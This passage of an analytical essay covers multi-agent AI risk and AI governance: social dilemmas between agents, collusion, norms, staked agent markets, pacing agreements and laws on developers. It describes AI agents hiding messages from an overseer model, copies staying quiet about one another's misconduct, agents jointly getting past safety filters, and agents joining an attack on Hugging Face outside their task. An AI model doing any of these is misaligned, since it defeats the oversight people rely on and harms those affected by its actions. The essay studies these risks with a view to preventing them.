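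But coding is also unusually easy to train for, because a computer can simulate a programmer's machine and run tests on the result. Mathematics helps to separate the effect of easy checking from that of demand. Computers can check many proofs, and AI systems have produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts even though few customers pay for proofs. This suggests that ease of checking matters a lot, although companies may also pursue mathematics for prestige or because the reasoning helps with code. Better evidence would come from work that customers pay a lot for but computers can't easily check, such as negotiation. If models improved at negotiation as fast as they do at coding, demand would probably be the reason.

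### Who chooses the signal

Supporters of design can reply that users steer only as far as developers let them. OpenAI chose to train on thumbs-up ratings, and Cursor chose the rewards for accepted and rejected suggestions. If Cursor had set those rewards at 0.5 and −0.5, the same programmers' responses would have trained the model to make a suggestion only when it had at least a 50% chance of acceptance.

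Developers can also cancel a preference they don't want. In the flattery example, subtracting 0.5 from the score of every flattering answer removes its advantage, so the model keeps flattering half the time no matter how strongly it is trained to raise its score. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in their idealised setting, such a penalty stops training from increasing sycophancy while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible.

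The penalty works only if developers can detect flattery, and a model may learn to flatter in ways the detector misses. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep behavior that users like. LMArena (2026), since renamed Arena, says that OpenAI, Google and xAI use its evaluations to make their models suit users' preferences. A company could test how much frankness its customers will accept by giving a random group a franker model and counting how many still use it six months later.

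## What the answer means for alignment

Work on alignment usually tries to make one model carry out the intentions of the people it serves, as when a developer makes a model more useful to its users by training it not to flatter them. But Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can each be aligned with their own users and still conflict if those users want different things. This conflict arises from interaction between trained agents at run time.

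### How two faithful agents can fail their users

Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose two people each send an agent to book dinner, and each agent can reserve either one table or every table it finds. In the grid below, the first number in each pair is the benefit to the first agent's user.

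| | Second agent reserves one | Second agent grabs |
|---|---|---|
| First agent reserves one | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First agent grabs | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a social dilemma. Each agent gets more for its user by grabbing than by holding back, whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other holds back, 1 instead of 0 if it grabs). So both grab, and each user gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have had if both agents had held back. Neither agent disobeyed or misunderstood anything. Two less capable agents that never thought of grabbing would have left both users better off.

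Developers could solve this by making each agent value the other user's benefit as well as its own user's. If the other user's benefit counts 0.7 times as much, holding back against a restrained agent is worth 3 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1, and grabbing is worth 5. Against an agent that grabs, holding back is worth 3.5 and grabbing is worth 1.7. Any weight above two thirds makes holding back better in both cases. But a user who switches to an agent that ignores other users then gets 5 instead of 3, so developers of considerate agents may lose customers.

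A fine like the herders' would change the agents' payoffs without changing the agents themselves. If every grab is fined 3, even a completely selfish agent does better by holding back. But if inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine has to be more than 8, because the expected fine must exceed the 2 that an agent gains by grabbing when the other holds back.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

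Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In one experiment, they trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. Although each copy had learned a good rule, the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

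Conflict means that agents with different goals reach a result that all of them could improve on, such as 1, 1 in the restaurant example. An unfair result such as 5, 0 doesn't count as conflict by this definition, because helping the second user would hurt the first. In GovSim, a simulation in which agents share a resource such as a fishing lake or a pasture, the best of 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs.

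In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete. Pricing programs, which German petrol stations began to adopt widely in 2017, raised margins by 9% in non-monopoly markets generally and by 28% in markets with two competitors. The programs worked well for the station owners, but drivers paid for it.

Better models should miscoordinate less, because they communicate and predict one another better. Hammond and colleagues don't expect the same improvement for conflict and collusion, which may get worse as agents become more capable. The driving and fishing experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so their failure rates are a poor guide to current agents. The restaurant dilemma doesn't depend on any weakness in the models.

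Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to these failures. Most of the examples here are theirs.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A trading program learned to distort a financial benchmark, which misled other traders |
| Network effects | A model rewrote news articles eight times, and correct answers to questions about them fell from about 96% to under 60% |
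| Selection pressures | Users keep the agents that beat rivals, so aggressive agents spread |
| Destabilising dynamics | Two pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until a biology textbook cost $24 million |
| Commitment and trust | Two agents would both accept a truce, but neither can prove that it will keep it |
| Emergent agency | Several models together get round safeguards that work on each of them alone |
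| Multi-agent security | One doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents |

The image spread quickly because every agent that received it could pass it on. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, 20 steps are enough to reach a million.

### Roles, norms and sanctions

Evans and colleagues, who think intelligence belongs to groups, propose institutional alignment, which seeks safety through the roles, rules and checks around agents. A court works because the judge, lawyers and jury have well-defined jobs, whoever fills them. In the same way, AI systems with different duties could audit one another. Evans and colleagues argue that training on human feedback can't scale to billions of agents because it resembles a parent correcting a child.

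That argument is weaker than it looks, because a billion agents may be copies of a few models, and a developer that corrects a model once has corrected all its later copies. Foreseeing every situation in which those copies will meet other agents is much harder, and rules for how agents deal with one another could help with that.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) describe how norms might supply such rules in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They argue that societies survive because norms, courts and legislatures keep disagreements about what matters under control, not because their members share some deep goal. They would therefore ask whether an AI system behaves appropriately for its setting, instead of looking for one set of values to build into every system.

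In this theory, people decide what to do by completing a pattern, much as a language model predicts the next words. A behaviour is a convention if people repeat it because of precedent. It is a norm if, by convention, strangers show approval of it or disapproval of its opposite. For example, people in a queue glare at anyone who pushes in, and newcomers learn to wait. Similarly, an AI booking agent might learn from restaurants' complaints that it shouldn't reserve every table, without anyone having to decide how much weight to give other diners' interests.

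Leibo and colleagues want communities to adapt AI systems to their own norms. For example, an assistant may swear with comedy writers but not in a kindergarten. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others in which even "silly rules", which have no direct effect on anyone's payoff, helped groups cope with uncertainty by giving members more information. If people reliably enforce a dress code, a newcomer can guess that they will also enforce the rule against theft.

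But norms can also protect bad behaviour. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this and give the example of slavery, which many societies once considered appropriate. Pricing programs that deter one another from undercutting by starting price wars could turn that practice into such a norm.

Leibo and colleagues also wrote that the most powerful AI systems had learned by imitating people and not through reinforcement learning, so a failure would look more like an actor forgetting which part to play. But developers have since come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Many agents in the attack on Hugging Face noted that it was outside their task and joined in anyway, so they failed even though they had some idea of what was appropriate.

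### A market with stakes and circuit breakers

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose more detailed mechanisms in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any task people routinely perform, may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that can do together what none of them can do alone. Developers would then have no single system to test or align.

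Their proposal is to have such agents trade inside a controlled market, or sandbox. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes the range of possibilities, from a sealed market for safe experiments to a fully permeable one, which amounts to letting agents take part in the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues prefer a market with a few monitored connections to the outside. Suppose an agent wants to handle a hospital's payments:

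1. It registers an identity that the market's operators can trace to its legal owner, and a role that limits which tools and data it can use.
2. It deposits a stake.
3. A tamper-proof log records what it does.
4. An independent AI overseer checks the work. If the agent was malicious or negligent, its stake goes to the injured party or to an insurance pool.

If market activity surges, automatic circuit breakers slow particular agents or pause all nonessential activity. The operators keep some of the trigger thresholds secret because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them.

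The stake works like the fine in the restaurant example. An agent gains 2 by grabbing from a restrained one, so a stake of 10 deters it if the overseer catches more than 20% of offences. Tomašev and colleagues also worry that careful agents will be slower and more expensive than careless ones and lose business to them. They suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but this would work only if buyers trusted the certificates.

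They haven't tested any of this experimentally, and one reason for expecting a patchwork has weakened. They noted that most models could complete only software tasks that take people less than three hours. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put one model, Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more. As single agents improve, AGI becomes less likely to arrive first as a group of agents. The market rules could still be useful, because cheap specialist agents and copies of the best models will deal with one another anyway.

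### Does every member have to be aligned first?

People who credit design for AI progress tend to answer that rules work only as well as the agents that follow and enforce them. Tomašev and colleagues largely agree. Their detailed plan for an institution still depends on well-designed agents, because its second layer of defence requires every agent to be individually aligned and to have a reliable off switch before it enters the market.

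Human institutions also rely on facts about people that may not hold for agents. A thief, for example, has one body, fears prison and is rarely much smarter than the police. An agent can escape a bad reputation by returning as a new copy. *Institutional AI* (2026), a study of collusion among language-model agents, lists this as an obstacle to anti-collusion measures, along with the difficulty of deciding which agent caused a joint result. Tying each agent to a legal owner helps, because the owner doesn't want to lose money. But the owner then has to know how to make the agent behave, which is a design problem.

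In *Governance by Design*, Ruan (2026) proposes institutions for open networks of agents, but concedes that deceptive agents will try to get around them. Ruan listed 64 functions that a viable agent society needs and found at most 19% of them in the network around OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. This suggests that agents on such networks currently have few institutions to obey. But the list comes from the sociologist Talcott Parsons's general theory of society, and Ruan hasn't shown that filling the gaps would make agents safer.

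A 2024 experiment by Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes supports the design side. They put copies of a model into a repeated social dilemma and let each generation inherit the successful strategies of the last. Hammond and colleagues report that populations of Claude cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time, while cooperation among GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and fell. The rules were the same, so the difference came from the models. Vallinder and Hughes also tried letting agents spend resources to punish one another. Claude agents, which already cooperated the most, used this to do even better, but the other models' agents did not benefit.

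This is only one game with old models, and a larger experiment could separate the effects of the two remedies. Researchers could build four populations, with considerate or selfish agents and with or without fines. If fines made selfish agents behave as well as considerate ones, even when the agents could hide what they did, institutions could partly replace aligning the individual agents. If fines worked only among considerate agents, developers would have to design agents to be considerate before relying on fines.

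Still, "align every member first" doesn't specify whom to align them with. Agents aligned only with their own users take all the tables. An agent that gives strangers a weight of 0.7 will sometimes act against its user's wishes, and somebody has to choose that number for people who disagree about it. Leibo and colleagues fear that choosing one answer for everyone would let one group impose its values on the rest.

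### When copies check copies

Tomašev and colleagues expect their layers of defence to be strong enough if the layers mostly fail for different reasons. Suppose each of four layers misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, all four layers miss only one dangerous action in 10,000. If half of each layer's misses come from a blind spot that all four share, at least 5% get through, 500 times as many. A shared blind spot is likely if the agents, the overseer and the monitoring software all run on one model. Hammond and colleagues expect a small number of similar models to power many agents, because few companies can afford to train the best ones.

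Agents can also hide things from an overseer that reads all their messages. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, one model had to hide a secret in an innocent-looking text for another model to decode, while an equally capable overseer watched. GPT-4 succeeded without detection 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while the older GPT-2 couldn't do it at all. This is a problem for Tomašev and colleagues' suggestion that groups of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI because their dealings are visible.

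Using a different model as the overseer would make shared mistakes less likely, but it could also make hidden messages harder to catch. The hidden messages got through more often when the two models shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. A copy of the agents' own model might recognise hints that a different model would miss. Using both kinds of overseer might therefore be safer than relying on either alone.

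Similarity can even help agents cooperate. In the restaurant example, an agent that faces its own copy might reason that the copy will probably make the same choice. If the two choose alike with probability p, the agent can expect 3p from holding back and p + 5(1 − p) from grabbing, so holding back is better when p is above 5/7, or about 71%. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's choice. Whether or not it is sound, the same reasoning could help copies collude. A copy that oversees other copies might keep quiet about their misconduct because it doesn't want them to report its own, even if it never communicates with them.

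### Testing agents together

Developers mostly test models one at a time. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) says that such tests can't predict collusion, cascading failures or leaks of information between agents. That is a little too strong, since tests of single agents explained the collective bias in the two-name version of the naming game. But real deployments have far too many possible histories to test in this way.

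Tests of groups have a similar problem. Developers need 20 tests to check 20 models individually, 190 to check every pair and 15,504 to check every group of five, before varying the task or the roles. They could start with the combinations that customers are most likely to use, and with groups of copies, where shared errors are most likely. They will have to find many of the other failures by watching agents after release. Lee and colleagues suggest auditing whole groups for agents that work together to get past a safety filter, since auditors who check each agent separately might find nothing wrong.

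## What the answer means for governance

Somebody needs the authority to audit groups of agents, and to stop a developer or an agent that fails. Who should have that authority, and over whom, depends partly on what drives AI progress. If rivalry drives it, governments have to deal with developers together, because no developer will go slower than the others for long. If design and compute matter most, governments can deal with each developer and its models. If populations of agents develop habits that nobody designed, somebody also has to write rules for how agents interact.

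### Getting rivals to slow down together

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, points out that the signers wanted the means to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

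Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a social dilemma among developers, in which no company can risk slowing down alone. The pauses of 2026 show that this is slightly overstated, but they lasted only weeks, and some people want much longer ones.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for an actual slowdown in September. He thinks it would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show the faults that researchers need to study. Today, he argues, an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

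1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises. Some banks work with government supervisors in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

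In November, Amodei added an outline for a law. As Diario TI explains, it would apply only to leading developers, and it includes the 60-to-90-day wait before a much more capable model may help build its successors. Companies could still use the new model for safety work during the wait.

This kind of wait limits how fast AI can speed up its own development. If a company took six months to build a model, and each model halved the time needed to build the next, ten generations would take just under 12 months. If the company had to wait 90 days before using each new model to work on the next, the nine waits would add about 27 months. Waits of 14 days, which Anthropic has adopted, would add about four months. The real delays would be shorter, because the company could keep working with older models while it waited.

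### Cheats, cartels and rivals who stay out

A slowdown is hard to enforce if nobody can see it. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date for Anthropic's delayed training run, so none can confirm the delay. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work during its 14-day wait. One small outside check is that the company mentioned the delay in its share-sale documents, where a false statement carries legal risk.

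Amodei's embedded evaluators could check much more, but thezvi reports that companies haven't given them access to everything an employee can see, partly to protect trade secrets. The rest of the plan depends on this access, so it matters a lot whether governments make it compulsory.

Competition law is another obstacle. Companies that agree to hold back better products can look like a cartel. The German petrol stations whose pricing programs raised margins show why governments distrust rivals that stop competing. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law that made every company wait would avoid much of the problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

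In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. A leader has an obvious interest in rules that preserve the current ranking. In his November proposal, Amodei partly answers this objection. He now says that self-regulation isn't enough, because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for aircraft and drugs.

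Rivals abroad could still ignore an American law. Chinese models trail American ones by seven months on average, so American companies would lose less than half of their lead during a single 90-day wait. They could lose all of it over three waits in a row if Chinese companies advance on their own, but much less if those companies depend on copying.

Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres. On 16 November the American government tightened its rules on this remote access, and China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the change, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. These controls might make a slowdown safer for American companies, but they also give China a reason to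 see the slowdown as a trick. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times had already called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development.

President Trump rejected a slowdown too, saying "whoever wins AI wins". Mark Zuckerberg suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed to Meta's decision to delay its Muse model. His argument is reasonable only if every developer notices the danger in time and can act on it.

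### What companies and governments have agreed

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred name for AI. The heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

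Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised access to other systems, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor and an independent committee of the board would then check the team. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord is not a law and names no common auditor or method of testing. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor without breaking its promise.

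The companies have since accepted some deadlines. At a meeting with officials on 3 December, they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will soon be able to see whether they meet at least the first. But the accord sets no limit on how fast anyone may develop AI. It calls for each company to control its own models, so it is closer to weak rules for developers than to an agreement among rivals to slow down.

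The United States and China have also avoided promising to slow down. In September they agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. The White House calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", while the Chinese government calls them an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

Before Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). After the meeting, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent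 says*, AsiaOne, 2026). Either country could keep that agreement without slowing its development of AI.

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says the channel would first require each government to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then require the two governments to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the September agreement may already be close to the most the two countries can manage. Supporters of pacing hope for more. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the talks to prepare ways to verify limits on automated AI research, in case the two governments later decide to slow down.

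### Rules for each developer

People who think design and compute drive AI progress can point out that only a few companies build the most capable models. Several laws therefore put duties on those companies.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Developers must document how they made a model and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the Act presumes that the model could cause large-scale harm. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and reduce any risks it finds. It must also protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and in August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to fine developers who neglect them.

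New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main duties apply to companies that earn more than $500 million a year and use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. They will have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. California already has a similar law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes adding regular reports on a company's overall risks and at least one independent evaluator.

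Compute is easy to measure but becomes a worse guide to danger each year. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance threefold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then matching a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today will take about 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years, which is below both the New York and the European thresholds. Amodei would instead have a government agency set thresholds for what models can do, and block models that exceed them without matching improvements in safety. However, a developer can count the calculations before training a model, but often learns what the model can do only afterwards.

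Reports and audits also work only if somebody can reject them. Thezvi doubts that a law could define risk reports in a way that stops a determined company from gaming them, and says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law while keeping another as its real policy. Amodei's proposal would let regulators block a release, a training run or a company's internal use of a model, which would give audits much more force than publication alone.

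The view that learners need other learners implies that regulators should also examine interaction during training, not only finished models. OpenAI had let agents communicate during some of the training that preceded the Hugging Face attack. Under Amodei's proposal, a developer would have to assess the risks when training began, and evaluators could examine the training itself. In OpenAI's case, evaluators might have asked what else the agents would learn from talking to one another.

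None of these laws requires two companies to test their agents together. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the European Act comes closest, since it lists collusion and conflict with other AI systems among the tendencies a developer should consider. But each developer considers only its own model. Two pricing agents from different companies could pass every required test and still learn to keep prices high when they interact.

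### Rules between agents

The third target is interaction at run time among agents that belong to different people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2025) compares the systems agents need with the shared systems that make the internet usable, such as the protocol that lets a browser check a website's identity. The paper calls for systems outside the agents that connect actions to whoever is responsible for them, shape how agents interact, and detect and repair harm.

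For example, a traveller's agent might book a room through a hotel's agent. The hotel uses an identifier to check whose agent it is dealing with, and a certificate to check what that agent may spend. A payment service holds the money until both sides have confirmed the terms. If the hotel's agent then charges for ten rooms by mistake, a log shows what happened and the service reverses the payment. None of this requires either agent to have good values, though somebody has to run the payment service and keep the log accurate.

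Records matter more when several companies are involved. All the agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack belonged to OpenAI, so one company held their transcripts. If the 1,200 agents had come from five companies, investigators would have needed all five to share their transcripts. Identifiers would also help the American and Chinese governments use their incident channel, because a government that finds an agent inside a hospital's computers needs to know where the agent came from to know whom to call.

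Official work on this has begun, but it is voluntary. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology started a programme on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents, control what they may do and record their actions.

Partial adoption of agent identifiers would leave large gaps. If 70% of agents carry identifiers and agents meet at random, both sides are identifiable in only 49% (0.7²) of their dealings. At 90% adoption, the figure is 81%. Criminals would be the last to adopt identifiers. Banks and shops could narrow these gaps by refusing to deal with unidentified agents, much as browsers warn people away from insecure websites, but this would also exclude people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a journalist's source.

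Identifying an agent's owner doesn't settle who should pay for harm. Amodei wants AI companies to stay liable when they fail to take reasonable care, and to share responsibility according to fault. That works when one company was careless. In the restaurant example, both agents did what their users wanted and both users ended up worse off, so a court might find nobody at fault. The stake that Tomašev and colleagues propose has the same limit, since an agent loses it only for malice or negligence. A rule against reserving more than one table would address the problem directly, but somebody has to foresee it or learn from the first cases.

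### Comparing the three targets

| What to govern | What has to be true | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of all leading developers | Rivalry keeps companies from being as careful as they would like, and outsiders can check who is cheating | Countries and companies that stay out, and harm from models that everyone built slowly |
| Each developer and its models | Tests of one company's models reveal most of the danger | Harm that appears only when different companies' agents meet |
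| Dealings between agents | Most agents carry identifiers, and services turn away those that don't | Dangers inside a company before release |

An agreement to slow down could work even if rivalry doesn't drive progress. A compulsory wait delays a company whose growth comes from its own chips and research as much as one that fears its rivals. Rivalry matters because it determines whether the agreement is necessary. If companies would pause for as long as safety required, regardless of what their rivals did, governments could leave the timing to them. The pauses of 2026 were too short to show that companies would do this.

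Rules for developers are the best place to start, because a government can impose them without waiting for its rivals or for most of the world's agents to adopt identifiers. They also let outsiders see what happens inside companies, which a pacing agreement requires, and make companies report incidents, which an incident channel requires. Rules for interactions between agents can begin where mistakes are expensive and the parties already keep records, as in banking. Governments should extend them quickly if well-tested agents from different companies start to cause harm together that the companies' tests didn't predict.
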